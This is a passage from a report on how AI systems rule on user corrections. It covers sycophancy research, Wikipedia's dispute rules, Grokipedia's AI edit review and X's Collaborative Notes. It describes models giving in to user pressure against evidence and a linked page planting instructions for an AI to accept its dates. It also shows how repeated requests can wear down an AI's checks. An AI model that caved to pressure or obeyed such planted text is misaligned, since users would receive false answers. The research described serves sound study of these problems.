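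All the notes in this experiment supported the correct answer, so a model could do well by trusting any note it received. To train a model to rule on corrections, a developer would also need notes that are forged, irrelevant, or honest but mistaken. As when evaluating rulings, the score should depend on the evidence the model had, not on whether the ruling turned out to be right.

### Removing sycophancy inside the model

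If caving depended on its own small set of weights, a developer could disable them and leave everything else alone. Shapira and colleagues tried this in two open models in their work on in-context updating. They used 512 examples of caving to estimate how much setting a given weight to zero would reduce the likelihood of each caving reply. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set 1,000 of the others to zero, about one in ten million.

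The altered models gave in to users less often, even with new questions and new forms of pressure, and they did almost as well as before on general tests. But they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools when their first answers were wrong. The researchers then repeated the selection using only examples in which models had followed reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original set, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples of giving in.

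Ma and colleagues found a similar overlap. They identified the 50 neurons (small computing units) that contributed most to caving and the 50 that contributed most to using evidence. On a test of common misconceptions, 32 to 45 neurons appeared in both groups, depending on the model.

Another method, called steering, adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. Lee derived the pattern from the difference between cases where a model kept a correct answer and cases where it caved. At one setting, steering cut Qwen3-4B's cave rate from 6.1% to zero, but its repair rate also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy didn't change.

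Lee then tried steering the model only when it was probably right. A program estimated this fairly well from the model's internal activity, but accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points. Perfect knowledge of which answers were right would have raised it by 6.9 points, but a system with that knowledge would have little need for help in ruling on corrections.

These steering results come from replies that left the model no space to reason. Lee also trained a program to predict which wrong answers a model would repair, then used it to predict which correct answers the model would abandon. The program helped with the second prediction when replies were short, but not when the model could write at length. The link between caving and repair may therefore be weaker in models that reason before they answer, though Lee did not repeat the successful steering experiment with long replies.

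In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) report a more targeted method. They retrained only the neurons that best predicted sycophancy, about 3% of those in one part of two Gemma-2 models. The rate at which the larger model chose the answer that agreed with the user fell from 98.7% to 60.8% on philosophical questions and from 98.6% to 83.4% on questions about language research. On political questions, the paper's figures show the rate rising from 74.2% to 86.1% in the larger model and from 50.2% to 79.6% in the smaller one, although the paper describes these results as an improvement.

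This doesn't contradict the pruning and steering results, because O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure repair. Their tests mostly concerned opinions, and none gave a model good evidence that it had made a mistake. Shapira, Ma and Lee all measured repair and found that reducing caving could also reduce repair.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports more promising results from changing how strongly a model responds to different parts of its input. A language model has a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. The model first copies out the passages of the input that contain user pressure and those that contain relevant information. When it writes its answer, the method reduces attention to the passages containing pressure and increases attention to those containing information.

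The researchers tested cases in which the user proposed one answer and a supplied passage supported another. With the method, Qwen3.5-9B followed the user in 5.5% of cases, down from 22.5%, and followed the passage in 58.2%, up from 44.0%. The method lost most of its benefit when the researchers gave it the same number of words chosen at random.

But He and colleagues used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so they didn't measure repair either. The passages that contradicted its answers were deliberately false, and the benchmark counted following them as a success. In a real ruling, the same method would give more influence to a planted page. It would be safer to check the user's page first and amplify it only if it passes.

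### What the instructions say

Prompting a model takes much less work than training it, but general advice seems to have little effect. The cautious prompt barely changed Llama's behaviour on knowledge questions. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, and its cave and repair rates each changed by less than one point. Shapira and colleagues found prompts that reduced deference to users, but the more a prompt reduced this deference, the more it tended to reduce the model's use of credible sources too, even though the prompts mentioned only users.

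Instructions that require a specific step may work better. Ashkinaze and colleagues' prompt to rate a source before answering at least improved source discernment. For corrections, a developer could tell the system to open the user's link and quote the sentence that supports the new date before deciding whether to accept it.

Laboratories also publish broader rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision that reorganised the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and honesty and transparency. OpenAI wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

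A system can be faithful to a user's intent without agreeing with the user's factual claims. Someone who writes "no, it was 1932" is making a claim rather than giving an instruction, and presumably wants the right year. The system would have to treat "write 1932 in my short story" differently, because then the user is deciding what the text should say.

A page that a user links to can also contain instructions. An earlier version of the Model Spec, from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), warned that a third party could mislead a model through malicious instructions hidden in a website. If the archive page contains an instruction for AI systems to accept its dates without checking them, the system should ignore that instruction and still consider the page's evidence.

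*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the writer of a newsletter about AI, compares the October 2026 revision with the old Model Spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that several reasons already support, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. For user corrections, a user who cites a plausible local web page contradicting a date the model is only fairly sure of would be a more useful example than the easy case of a user who insists that the Earth is flat.

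## How Wikipedia settles disputes over facts

Wikipedia's volunteers have argued over facts like the bridge's opening date since 2001 and have written detailed rules for handling these disputes. Each language edition makes its own rules, and those described here are the English edition's.

### One date, from first edit to arbitration

Suppose the article on the bridge gives its opening year as 1931. Tom, who lives nearby, changes it to 1932. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, editors can presume everyone accepts an edit until somebody disputes or reverts it. Tom's year therefore stands until Ruth, who wrote the sentence, changes it back.

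Tom shouldn't simply restore 1932. Wikipedia forbids editors to keep undoing each other's changes, even if they explain themselves each time. He can try wording that meets Ruth's objection, such as giving one date for the ribbon-cutting and another for the first traffic. Otherwise he should start a discussion on the article's public talk page. According to Wikipedia's dispute resolution page, almost every later stage requires the two to have tried this first, and arguing in the short notes attached to edits doesn't count.

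If they get stuck, either can ask for a third opinion, which Wikipedia's third opinion page limits to disputes between two editors. Tom describes the disagreement in a line or two, worded as if he and Ruth had written it together. A volunteer with no stake reads both sides and gives a reasoned opinion, which neither editor has to follow. If nobody takes the case within six days, it can drop off the list, and Tom may relist it only once.

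Tom could also go to a noticeboard, a public page where editors who know a particular policy answer questions about it. If his case depends on the county archive's page, he can ask on the reliable sources noticeboard whether it is reliable enough to support an opening date. On the dispute resolution noticeboard, volunteers moderate a discussion and look for a compromise.

A request for comment is the form of appeal that reaches the most editors. An editor in the dispute posts a neutral question on the talk page, and a program notifies editors who have signed up for such notices. The program removes the request's notice after 30 days, whether or not the editors have agreed. An editor who took no part can close the discussion by summarizing its outcome. Wikipedia's non-admin closure page bars editors from closing a discussion if they stated a preference in it or were improperly invited to it.

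The last stage is arbitration, in which a committee of editors makes binding decisions about behaviour. If Tom has been harassing Ruth, the committee can ban him from Wikipedia, but it will not choose between 1931 and 1932. Administrators, the volunteers who can block accounts and lock pages, don't rule on content either. The person who closes the request for comment comes closest to judging the date, but does so by assessing what other editors found and argued. An AI system that rules on a correction usually has to find the evidence as well.

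### The rules that decide the outcome

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a published source even when an editor is certain that a statement is true. Tom's memory of the opening day is therefore not an acceptable source. A document in a public archive qualifies, and so would a date carved on the bridge, because the policy treats inscriptions in plain sight as published.

The burden of proof lies with whoever adds or restores a statement. If Tom changes a date from 1931 to 1932, he needs a source, and so does Ruth if she changes it back. If neither can cite one, any editor may remove the date. Editors often add a "citation needed" label first to give others time to find a source, but they should immediately remove unsourced claims that could harm a living person.

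Once Tom cites a source that he honestly thinks is sufficient, anyone who then removes 1932 must name a specific problem, for example that the source is unreliable or doesn't give that year. An AI system could apply the same rule to its own refusals, so that "I'm not convinced" would not be enough to reject a page that the user had supplied in good faith.

Academic and peer-reviewed publications are usually the most reliable sources on subjects such as history and medicine. University textbooks, books from respected publishers and reputable newspapers are also acceptable. But reliability depends on the claim, and a newspaper that is a good source on the bridge is a poor one on drug doses. Personal websites and social media posts are mostly not acceptable, except when established experts write about their own field or people write about themselves. People's statements about themselves can't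 support exceptional claims or claims about others. Savage's post could have supported a sentence about his own career, but not one about a *National Review* writer.

Wikipedia requires several high-quality sources for exceptional claims, which is consistent with the odds rule. Editors may not cite Wikipedia itself or sites that copy it. An AI system needs the same ban on citing pages that repeat its own answers.

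Wikipedia editors keep a list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, that summarises their past discussions of particular publications. It covers only sources they have discussed repeatedly, so a small county archive probably won't be on it. Editors can also "deprecate" a source that is nearly always unacceptable. According to a 2021 copy of Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, the main purpose is to avoid repeating the same argument endlessly. An editor who tries to cite a deprecated source may see an automatic warning, and software may undo the edit if the editor isn't logged in.

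When good sources disagree, the article should report each view and give more space to the better-supported one. This resembles marking a claim as disputed, but it requires a disagreement between published sources, so Ruth and Tom's quarrel would not qualify by itself.

Editors settle the remaining disputes by consensus, which depends on the quality of the arguments, not the number of votes. "I just don't like it" usually carries no weight, however many people write it. If a discussion ends without agreement, the text normally stays as it was before the disputed change, but editors usually remove disputed claims about living people.

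An AI system should be careful about copying the first of those defaults, "keep what was there before". A sentence on Wikipedia may have survived years of readers who could have changed it, but an AI's answer may be ten seconds old, so the default would favor the system's first guess without good reason.

Wikipedia's rules also exclude some good reasoning, because they forbid editors to combine sources into a conclusion that none of them states. Suppose a dated photograph shows an unfinished bridge in December 1931 and a bus timetable shows traffic crossing it in February 1932. Together they are strong evidence against 1931, but Tom could not use them to write "opened in early 1932". The ban makes sense for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, because clever-looking deductions are easy to produce and hard for volunteers to check. In a conversation, an AI system can give the deduction if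 it explains the steps and doesn't claim that a source states the conclusion.

### Edit requests

Edit requests are Wikipedia's closest equivalent to user corrections. Some articles are locked to new or unregistered users, and people with a conflict of interest should not normally edit the articles concerned. Both groups can instead propose a change on the talk page for another editor to make.

According to Wikipedia's edit requests page, a request should give the exact wording, in a form such as "change X to Y", and a reliable source where the change needs one. The change should be uncontroversial or already have other editors' support. It is best to request different changes one at a time, but a single request should cover the same change on several pages and list them all.

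The editor who answers either makes the change or explains why not. If the request is vague, the editor can ask for exact wording and a source with a standard reply that begins "it's not clear what changes you want to be made". Belmont's first request to Grok would probably have received this reply. The requester can add what is missing and reopen the request, or dispute a refusal on the talk page and then go through the stages that Tom and Ruth followed.

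An AI system could adopt almost all of this process and do some of the user's work too. When somebody writes "no, it was 1932", the system can restate this as "change 1931 to 1932" and ask whether that is what they meant. It can also answer immediately, while Wikipedia's volunteers take from a day to several months. At one point the page listed 136 pending requests from people with conflicts of interest.

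But volunteers can decline any request that looks controversial and tell the person to get other editors' agreement first. The AI usually has nobody to refer a dispute to in a conversation, so it has to handle the hard cases too.

### How often the procedures produce an answer

Jane Im, Amy Zhang and two colleagues examined requests for comment on the English Wikipedia from 2011 to 2017 and interviewed ten of the editors who closed them most often. Their dataset, *rfc.sql* (Im, 2018), contains 7,316 requests. According to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, editors formally closed about 57% of them. About 33% went stale, meaning that the notice was removed without any resolution. In the remaining 10% or so, the participants agreed so clearly that nobody needed to formally close the request.

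Some discussions failed because the opening question was unclear or deliberately biased. In others, the participants bickered until nobody wanted to read the long thread, or the subject was too obscure to attract outsiders. The researchers trained a program on features such as the length of the discussion and the experience of the people in it. One week after a discussion began, the program could predict with 75% accuracy whether it would go stale.

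An AI could help with most of these problems. It could reject biased questions before anyone answers them, and it can read very long threads. But the study measured whether discussions ended. A discussion can close on the wrong answer or go stale while the article is right, so the 57% doesn't measure how often Wikipedia gets disputed facts right.

Wikipedia has also tried collecting corrections from readers on a large scale. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the encyclopedia, tested several versions of an Article Feedback Tool. The fifth version put a comment box on article pages so readers could point out problems without learning to edit. The archived *Wikipedia Article Feedback corpus* holds 1,549,842 messages from the English, French and German editions.

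Wikipedia's editors could not keep up with the posts that came in through its Article Feedback tool. *Article Feedback tool faces community resistance* (The ed17, 2013), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*, reports an average of 4,100 posts a day and says editors moderated fewer than 10% of them. The tool was then on only a tenth of English articles, and the Wikimedia Foundation expected more than 30,000 posts a day if it were on all of them.

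According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Article feedback/Version 5/Report*, editors marked an average of 12% of posts as useful. They marked 46% as needing no action and 17% as inappropriate. The counts for individual editions show why the 12% needs care:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 672,000 | 223,000 |
| Comments nobody reviewed | 560,000 | 56,000 |
| Comments editors featured or resolved | 65,000 | 25,000 |
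| Those as a share of all comments | about 10% | about 11% |
| Those as a share of reviewed comments | over half | about 15% |

The two editions look similar only because the overall share counts every unread comment as a failure. English editors reviewed a small fraction of their comments and probably concentrated on those that looked promising. French editors reviewed three-quarters of theirs, so 15% may better represent what readers send in.

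A separate test found a higher share of useful comments. The Foundation asked 18 editors to rate a sample, with two people rating each comment. In that sample, 39% of comments were rated useful by both raters and 66% by at least one. But the Foundation had recruited people who already moderated feedback, and they may have been unusually patient with it. In the discussion below The ed17's article, one editor who looked closely at about 200 comments estimated that closer to 10% were useful.

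All these figures count any comment that suggested an improvement, including requests for more detail, so the share that correctly identified a factual error must have been smaller.

In February 2013, about 63% of some 175 editors voted against using the tool widely on the English edition. The Foundation removed it from the English and French editions in March 2014, although 70% of the people who answered its survey had liked it. The Foundation's team listed "Nobody likes a pile of homework" among the lessons it recorded.

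A language model changes this calculation because it can read every comment. Suppose 12% of comments are useful, and a model passes on 90% of the useful ones and 10% of the rest. From 1,000 comments, editors would receive 108 useful ones and 88 useless ones, so more than half of the 196 would be worth reading. These error rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones. With rates like these, a fairly ordinary filter could have made the tool bearable without letting the AI rule on any corrections.

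### Fake crowds and a captured encyclopedia

A sock puppet is an extra account that someone uses to pretend to be a different person. Wikipedia's consensus policy forbids using one to influence a discussion, and editors can report suspected cases to a dedicated investigations page. Canvassing means inviting people to a discussion in a way that biases the result, such as contacting only those who will agree. Neutral invitations are allowed. The policy also discourages forum shopping, in which an editor raises the same question in one place after another until somebody gives the desired answer.

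The rule that arguments outweigh numbers protects against people who use many accounts. If Tom creates twenty accounts that all write "it was 1932", he has still given only one reason. Where numbers do matter, methods such as bridging deal with this problem by giving less weight to support from like-minded voters.

Forum shopping is an even bigger problem for AI systems, because a user can start a new conversation as often as they like and the answer may vary by chance. Somebody on Wikipedia is likely to remember the last discussion, but an AI system usually has no record of it unless its developer has given it a shared log of past rulings.

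These defences depend on honest people to enforce them, and for more than a decade the Croatian Wikipedia had too few. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) describes how a group of nationalist administrators, led by the user Kubura, inserted disinformation into articles. One editor who helped to investigate said that Kubura had an "army of socks", meaning fake accounts. According to an academic study quoted in The Signpost (2024), the group took complete control of the site's governance and blocked people who disagreed. The group's fake accounts made its policies look popular.

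Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's own report, which found "profound distortion of content in hundreds of articles". The administrators had deflected complaints about bias by discrediting and bullying the people who made them. In November 2020, Kubura was banned from all Wikimedia projects through a request for comment open to users from other projects.

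An honest Croatian editor could have followed every stage of the dispute procedure and lost at each one, because the same group controlled them all, so the remedy had to come from outside. An AI encyclopedia has a similar weakness if one company's model writes the articles, rules on the corrections and decides the appeals. If the developer has given that model a slant, the encyclopedia can be biased without anyone using fake accounts to take it over. Its users need a way to appeal to someone the developer doesn't control.

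### What an AI judge can take over

Written standards are the easiest part of Wikipedia's system to copy. A developer can put the burden of proof and the ranking of sources in the model's instructions, and require the model to name the rule behind each ruling. The model may still apply these standards badly. The source preferences that Schuster and colleagues found in models roughly match the order Wikipedia's rules would give for the bridge, but the models Ashkinaze and colleagues tested could hardly tell good news sites from bad ones. A stored list of ratings, like Wikipedia's perennial sources list, would give the model information it evidently doesn't use on its own.

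Judging the quality of arguments is harder. Chen and colleagues' models gave more weight than people did to signs of expertise, while Wikipedia gives none to an editor's mere claim to be an engineer. To remove such claims, along with flattery and insults, the developer could have one model reduce each side's case to its sources and reasoning before another model judges it.

Under Wikipedia's closing rule, the system that wrote "1931" could not rule on a challenge to it. A fresh copy of the model that sees the claim and the evidence, but not the argument with the user, is partly uninvolved, and Dutta and colleagues' experiment suggests that removing the conversation can help. But a copy has the same weaknesses as the original, so a different company's model or a person would be a better judge of an important dispute.

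An AI system can also escalate disputes as Wikipedia does, and can do it much faster. It might search the web when a user raises an ordinary objection, consult a second model if the sources conflict, and send people only the cases that are most harmful or hardest to resolve. Each step should bring in something new, which asking the same model three times doesn't do. When Wikipedia's later stages work, it is because they attract editors who may know other sources.

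Someone who asks a question in a conversation and wants the answer now can't wait 30 days for volunteers. Volunteers may also be hard to find. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026) examined 284 language editions of Wikipedia and found that the number of administrators was falling in almost two-thirds of the highly active ones, mainly because too few new people took on the role.

One advantage of a slow process is that it gives people with evidence time to notice the dispute. For shared text, an AI system can get some of that benefit by ruling immediately and then inviting evidence for a few weeks. Tom's neighbour may have the programme from the opening ceremony but is unlikely to see the question on the first day.

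## AI systems that already decide on suggested corrections

The language model Grok writes Grokipedia's articles and rules on suggested changes to them. In the site's first months, the median decision took about three minutes, according to Tow Center figures that DiResta and Robertson cite. Wikipedia's volunteers can take months to answer an edit request. Grok also decides what to do with people's suggestions in X's Collaborative Notes, but human raters decide whether the public sees the result.

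### How Grokipedia rules on a suggestion

At its launch in October 2025, Grokipedia did not accept suggestions from readers. Version 0.2 added them about a month later. Hart, in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, describes the procedure:

1. The reader highlights a passage and clicks "Suggest Edit".
2. The reader fills in a form with a summary of the change. They can also propose new wording and cite sources, but don't have to do either.
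3. Grok approves or rejects the suggestion and gives its reasons.
4. If Grok approves the suggestion, it changes the article itself.

Each article has a public log of suggestions, with Grok's decision and reasons beside each one. A suggestion starts as "in review", becomes "approved" or "rejected", and is marked "implemented" once Grok has made the change.

When a reader highlights a passage, the system doesn't have to guess which claim they dispute. Someone who highlights "1931" in the bridge's article and writes "1932" has made a specific request in a few seconds. But Grokipedia gave readers no guidance on sources or style, and Hart found that many requests were jumbled. Like Wikipedia, Grokipedia could require a source for any new fact and still let readers complain that an existing claim has none.

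Grok also sends suggestions to itself. They seem to come from trending topics and daily news on X, and by early 2026 they made up more than three-quarters of all suggestions, according to a Tow Center analysis that CJR published in February. Some were wrong. On January 31, 2026, Grok proposed adding to the article on Elon Musk that the Jeffrey Epstein files had never mentioned him, although a batch released the day before mentioned him several times.

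Grok rejected about a third of its own suggestions. But its review adds less protection than readers might expect from that rate, because Grok may repeat its own mistake when it checks a suggestion.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

The Tow Center found that Grok accepted 70% of human suggestions and about two-thirds of its own. DiResta and Robertson later examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 Grokipedia pages. They found that Grok had approved or implemented 76.5% of the factual suggestions before it stopped ruling in April 2026. They searched for pages with Grokipedia's search box, which lists the most-viewed matches first, so their sample favours popular subjects. The 76.5% may be too low, because Grokipedia had relabelled some approved suggestions as rejected.

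These are rates of acceptance, and a system can accept 70% of suggestions while ruling well or badly. Let *s* be the share of suggestions that are sound, *t* the share of sound suggestions that the system accepts, and *f* the share of unsound ones that it accepts. Then:

acceptance rate = *st* + (1 − *s*)*f*

share of correct rulings = *st* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)

The acceptance rate is one number, and it depends on three unknown ones. The three imaginary systems below all accept 70% of suggestions:

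| System | Suggestions that are sound | Sound ones accepted | Unsound ones accepted | Correct rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 80% | 85% | 10% | 86% |
| Rules at random | 80% | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| Believes too much | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |

A high acceptance rate could mean that most suggestions are good, that Grok is easy to persuade, or both. The small gap between the acceptance rates for human suggestions and Grok's own doesn't show that Grok favours humans, because people and Grok may propose different kinds of changes.

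Grok also rejects suggestions for reasons unrelated to truth. It once proposed adding that the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the addition as "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance". That may be good editing, but it means the rejected third of Grok's suggestions includes true statements.

An audit could supply the missing numbers. Suppose checkers examine random samples of 200 approved and 200 rejected suggestions and find that 90% of the approved ones and 30% of the rejected ones were sound. At a 70% acceptance rate, Grok would then have accepted 630 of the 720 sound suggestions in every 1,000 (87.5%) and 70 of the 280 unsound ones (25%). Samples of this size would put the measured 90% and 30% each within about seven points of the true figure, which is precise enough to distinguish a careful system from a random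 one.

The audit should also report results separately for the busiest users, because their requests could make the overall acceptance rate a poor guide to how Grok treats someone who writes in once about a mistake in their own biography. More than half of the human contributors in DiResta and Robertson's sample suggested only one edit, while 13 people made 42.6% of the human requests, nearly 40,000 in all. One of them submitted over 8,000 corrections to 4,000 pages. If Grok accepted 90% of these 13 people's requests and 70% of human requests overall, it would have accepted only about 55% of everyone else's.

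### Opposite rulings on similar requests

Hart found two requests about the same passage in Musk's biography, a quotation linking the fall of Rome to low birth rates. One user wrote that "the veracity of this statement should be verified", and Grok rejected the request as unnecessary. Grok then accepted a similar request in different words and added the kind of information it had called unnecessary. In the Savage case, too, Grok gave opposite judgments of the same blog post.

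A single pair of requests can't show whether the wording changed the ruling or whether Grok's rulings would have varied anyway. A developer could test this by submitting one request many times in identical words, then many times in different words. If the rulings vary as much with identical wording as with different wording, chance is the likely cause. If they vary much more when the wording changes, users can learn which phrases get a correction accepted.

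Both causes make the system easier to exploit, because a user can keep asking. Suppose Grok accepts a particular bad suggestion with probability *q* each time, and its decisions are independent. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success (*q*), at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89% of the time. One success is enough, because the text then stays changed until somebody objects. A system that remembers earlier requests can make the tenth attempt as hard as the first by asking what evidence is new. It can also rule several times before publishing and treat disagreement among the rulings as a sign that the case is close.

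Hart saw repeated requests to understate the Holocaust death toll, and Grok had rejected them all. On Wikipedia, volunteers had restricted who could edit the corresponding pages, so one editor's careless ruling was less likely to let such a change through. Hart found no clear sign of a similar safeguard on Grokipedia.

Separate rulings can also leave an article inconsistent, even if each looks reasonable alone. Users disagreed over which name and pronouns Musk's biography should use for his transgender daughter, Vivian. Grok ruled on each passage as requests came in, and the article ended up with a mixture. Grok should have treated these requests as one question, settled it, and applied the answer throughout.

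### Five months without rulings

On April 24, 2026, Grok approved 12 suggestions for the article on ChatGPT. Every later suggestion for that article was still "in review" when DiResta and Robertson published their findings on August 5. They found the same halt on large political articles associated with both parties and on a second-division football club's page.

They had first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted an easy correction. SpaceX had gone public on June 12, but the company's article still didn't mention the listing. Their suggestion joined several others for the same change, some of which had been waiting since the day after the listing. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no change to the text of any article.

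In DiResta and Robertson's sample, 97% of suggestions carried the label "UPDATE_INFORMATION", which they treat as marking factual corrections. Grok had been approving most of the suggestions until it stopped, so spam doesn't explain the halt. Grok's own suggestions had declined earlier, between March and mid-April, so the shutdown seems to have begun inside the company. xAI gave no public explanation. One frequent contributor wrote that someone from the company had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would end.

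By August, 13,002 suggestions were awaiting a decision. People sent an average of 216 a week after April, which would account for only about 3,200 of them. If both figures cover the same pages, most of the backlog predated the halt, and Grok had been leaving some suggestions undecided while it answered others in minutes.

An unanswered suggestion leaves the disputed text up, just as a rejected one does, but the reader gets no reasons and can't tell whether to send better evidence or wait. The American law on credit files prevents this with a deadline. An encyclopedia could at least label a claim as disputed when its review is overdue and a reader has supplied a source that passes basic checks. If reviews have stopped, it should also say so on its front page, so that readers don't prepare corrections that no system will read.

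In late September, Grok resumed checking some articles and processing users' suggestions, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish news report from September 30. The articles it had already checked included those on Barack Obama and Musk, according to Монахова's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, a report on a Russian business site. It is unclear whether Grok also processed the suggestions that had piled up.

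Version 0.3 followed almost immediately. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese report from October 1, describes a new logo and a redesigned home page with featured articles, popular articles and the latest edits. The live edits page now shows more changes at once, which is useful because DiResta and Robertson had found the old feed returning an error in March. The tables of basic facts at the top of articles also look better. These changes all concern presentation, so Grok probably still rules on suggestions through the procedure Hart described, and there is no sign in the update that its decisions have become more consistent.

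### How Collaborative Notes revises a draft

X introduced Collaborative Notes in February 2026. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, describe how a note develops:

1. A contributor with a good record of writing notes flags a post as possibly misleading.
2. Grok reads the post, the replies, any pictures or video, and any existing notes. It checks sources and drafts a note. Automatic filters discard drafts that look like spam, have an unusual style, aren't in English, or get a low accuracy estimate from a language model. The system tries up to ten times before giving up.
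3. Contributors rate the draft "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can write suggestions. After at least five ratings, a formula gives the note one of three statuses: helpful, not helpful, or in need of more ratings. X shows a note to the public only if its status is helpful.
4. The AI decides whether to write a new version. It considers whether the story has changed, whether to adopt any suggestions, and whether the new version would differ enough to be worth publishing. It then tells contributors whether it accepted their suggestions.
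5. X locks the note's status after two weeks without a change.

The AI replaces a note fairly readily if raters found it unhelpful. Once they rate it helpful, the AI needs a very strong reason to change it, unless the note is inaccurate. This makes sense because the raters approved specific wording, and a rewrite could lose what appealed to people on different sides.

The higher bar also protects an existing text only after it has earned that protection. The exception for inaccuracy is essential, though, because a note that many people liked may still contain a wrong date. A user with good evidence of an error should not also have to overcome the note's popularity.

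### Which suggestions the AI adopts

De and colleagues collected every collaborative note up to May 5, 2026. The data include 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Only about 10,600 of those responses, or 5%, included a written suggestion, and the rest gave only a rating.

The researchers had GPT-5.5 sort the suggestions by purpose, and its choices agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 100. After they set aside 143 suggestions that were incomplete or incomprehensible, the rest fell into seven types:

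| Purpose of the suggestion | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge a claim in the note | The full clip shows that the speaker meant something else | 40.1% |
| Comment on policy or whether the post needs a note | "Note not needed" | 21.4% |
| Add context | Explain how net worth differs from cash | 15.7% |
| Criticise a source | Wikipedia isn't reliable enough | 7.3% |
| Express a personal or moral judgment | An accusation against the note's author | 6.7% |
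| Object to the use of AI | Leave notes to the community | 4.8% |
| Improve wording or format | Put the sources on a new line | 4.1% |

Nearly half of the suggestions (48.8%) contained nothing anyone could verify. About 38% had no link but gave a name, date or other detail the AI could look up, and only about 13% included a link.

The AI adopted 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of suggestions about wording or format, but only 4% of objections to AI and 1.2% of personal judgments. Challenges to facts and requests for context were also among the suggestions it used most, while it rarely adopted subjective views about policy. It adopted specific suggestions and those with checkable details more often than vague ones.

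This is roughly the order one would want, since an insult contains little that could improve a note. But the figures don't show whether the AI chose well among suggestions of the same type. If one person says a video dates from 2024 and another says 2023, both suggestions count as challenges to a claim, though at most one is right.

These adoption rates also aren't comparable with Grokipedia's 70%. Grokipedia accepts or rejects each suggestion separately, whereas a new version of a note may have to combine several suggestions that contradict each other. De and colleagues also used another Grok model, with X's own prompt, to judge whether each suggestion appeared in the next version. They counted partial adoption as adoption, but told the model to answer "no" when in doubt, so it may have missed some suggestions that the note-writing AI had used.

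### Whether the revisions help

De and colleagues measured improvement with X's helpfulness score, which is high when raters with different political views find a note helpful. On average, the final version of a note scored higher than the first, although scores often fell along the way. Notes with seven or more versions gained more than notes with two or three.

Part of that gain may be a statistical effect. The AI revises notes more readily when raters dislike them, and some notes score low only because they happened to get a few unusually harsh raters. A new version of such a note would tend to score higher even if it were no better. De and colleagues also found a large improvement from the first version to the best one, but the best of several uncertain scores will usually be higher than the first even if the notes haven't improved. Comparing the first version with the final one is fairer,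 and a test in which the AI revised only a random subset of notes would be better still.

To find out which suggestions mattered, the researchers examined 285 revisions that had adopted at least one suggestion and had scores both before and after. They allowed for the note's starting score, which deals with some of the bad-luck problem, and for the number of suggestions. Three types went with significantly larger gains in the score:

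- challenges to a claim in the note (+0.085)
- comments on policy or on whether the post needed a note (+0.086)
- changes to wording or format (+0.081)

Added context and criticism of sources were also associated with gains in the helpfulness score, but these could have been chance. The AI was most willing to adopt criticism of its sources, but raters didn't clearly reward it for doing so. Including a link or other checkable details made no significant difference to the gain either. That is a good reason not to use the helpfulness score alone to train a system that rules on facts, because a better source can make a note more reliable without making it more popular.

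Suggestions from people who had rated many collaborative notes were associated with larger gains (+0.037), and those from people with extreme political leanings with smaller ones (−0.034). Most participants were experienced contributors. They had cast an average of 936 ratings, compared with 252 among people who rated other notes, and 83.3% had earned the right to write notes themselves. They were also more politically polarised. De and colleagues found no sign that longer experience on the platform by itself led to better suggestions, so newer contributors might bring useful knowledge.

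### Why few of the notes reach readers

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes achieved helpful status, compared with 9.0% of notes that people wrote alone and 14.1% of notes that AI programs wrote alone. Counting each version of a collaborative note separately would exaggerate this gap, but not by much, because only about 3.3% of the posts would have received a helpful note even if every successful version belonged to a different post.

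The main problem seems to be a shortage of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, just enough for the formula to score one version. AI-written notes had a median of 12 raters, and human-written notes had 23. A revision may improve a note, but each new version counts as a new note, so its ratings start again from zero. Of the people who rated a first version, 40.9% came back to rate the second and 21.7% to rate the fifth.

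The posts also differ, since no one had proposed another type of note on 76.5% of those with a collaborative one. These posts may be harder to check or may interest fewer people, so the comparison doesn't prove that working with Grok makes a note worse. Even with a success rate of 1.8%, collaborative notes add something, because 65.9% of the posts on which one became helpful had no other helpful note.

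De and colleagues suggest inviting earlier raters back and carrying some of their support over to the new version. The formula could use the people who rated both versions to estimate how far opinion had shifted, then adjust everyone else's ratings to match. This would save a lot of effort when the AI only fixes a comma, but it would be dangerous when the AI changes a fact, because approvals of "1931" would count toward publishing "1932". A safer rule would carry ratings over only when the factual claims stay the same.

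They also propose using the past success of each type of suggestion to decide which new ones to adopt, instead of relying entirely on a language model's judgment. That record could help set the prior odds that a suggestion is useful. Each suggestion still needs to be checked, though, because anyone could present a false claim in the form that usually succeeds.

### Who has the last word

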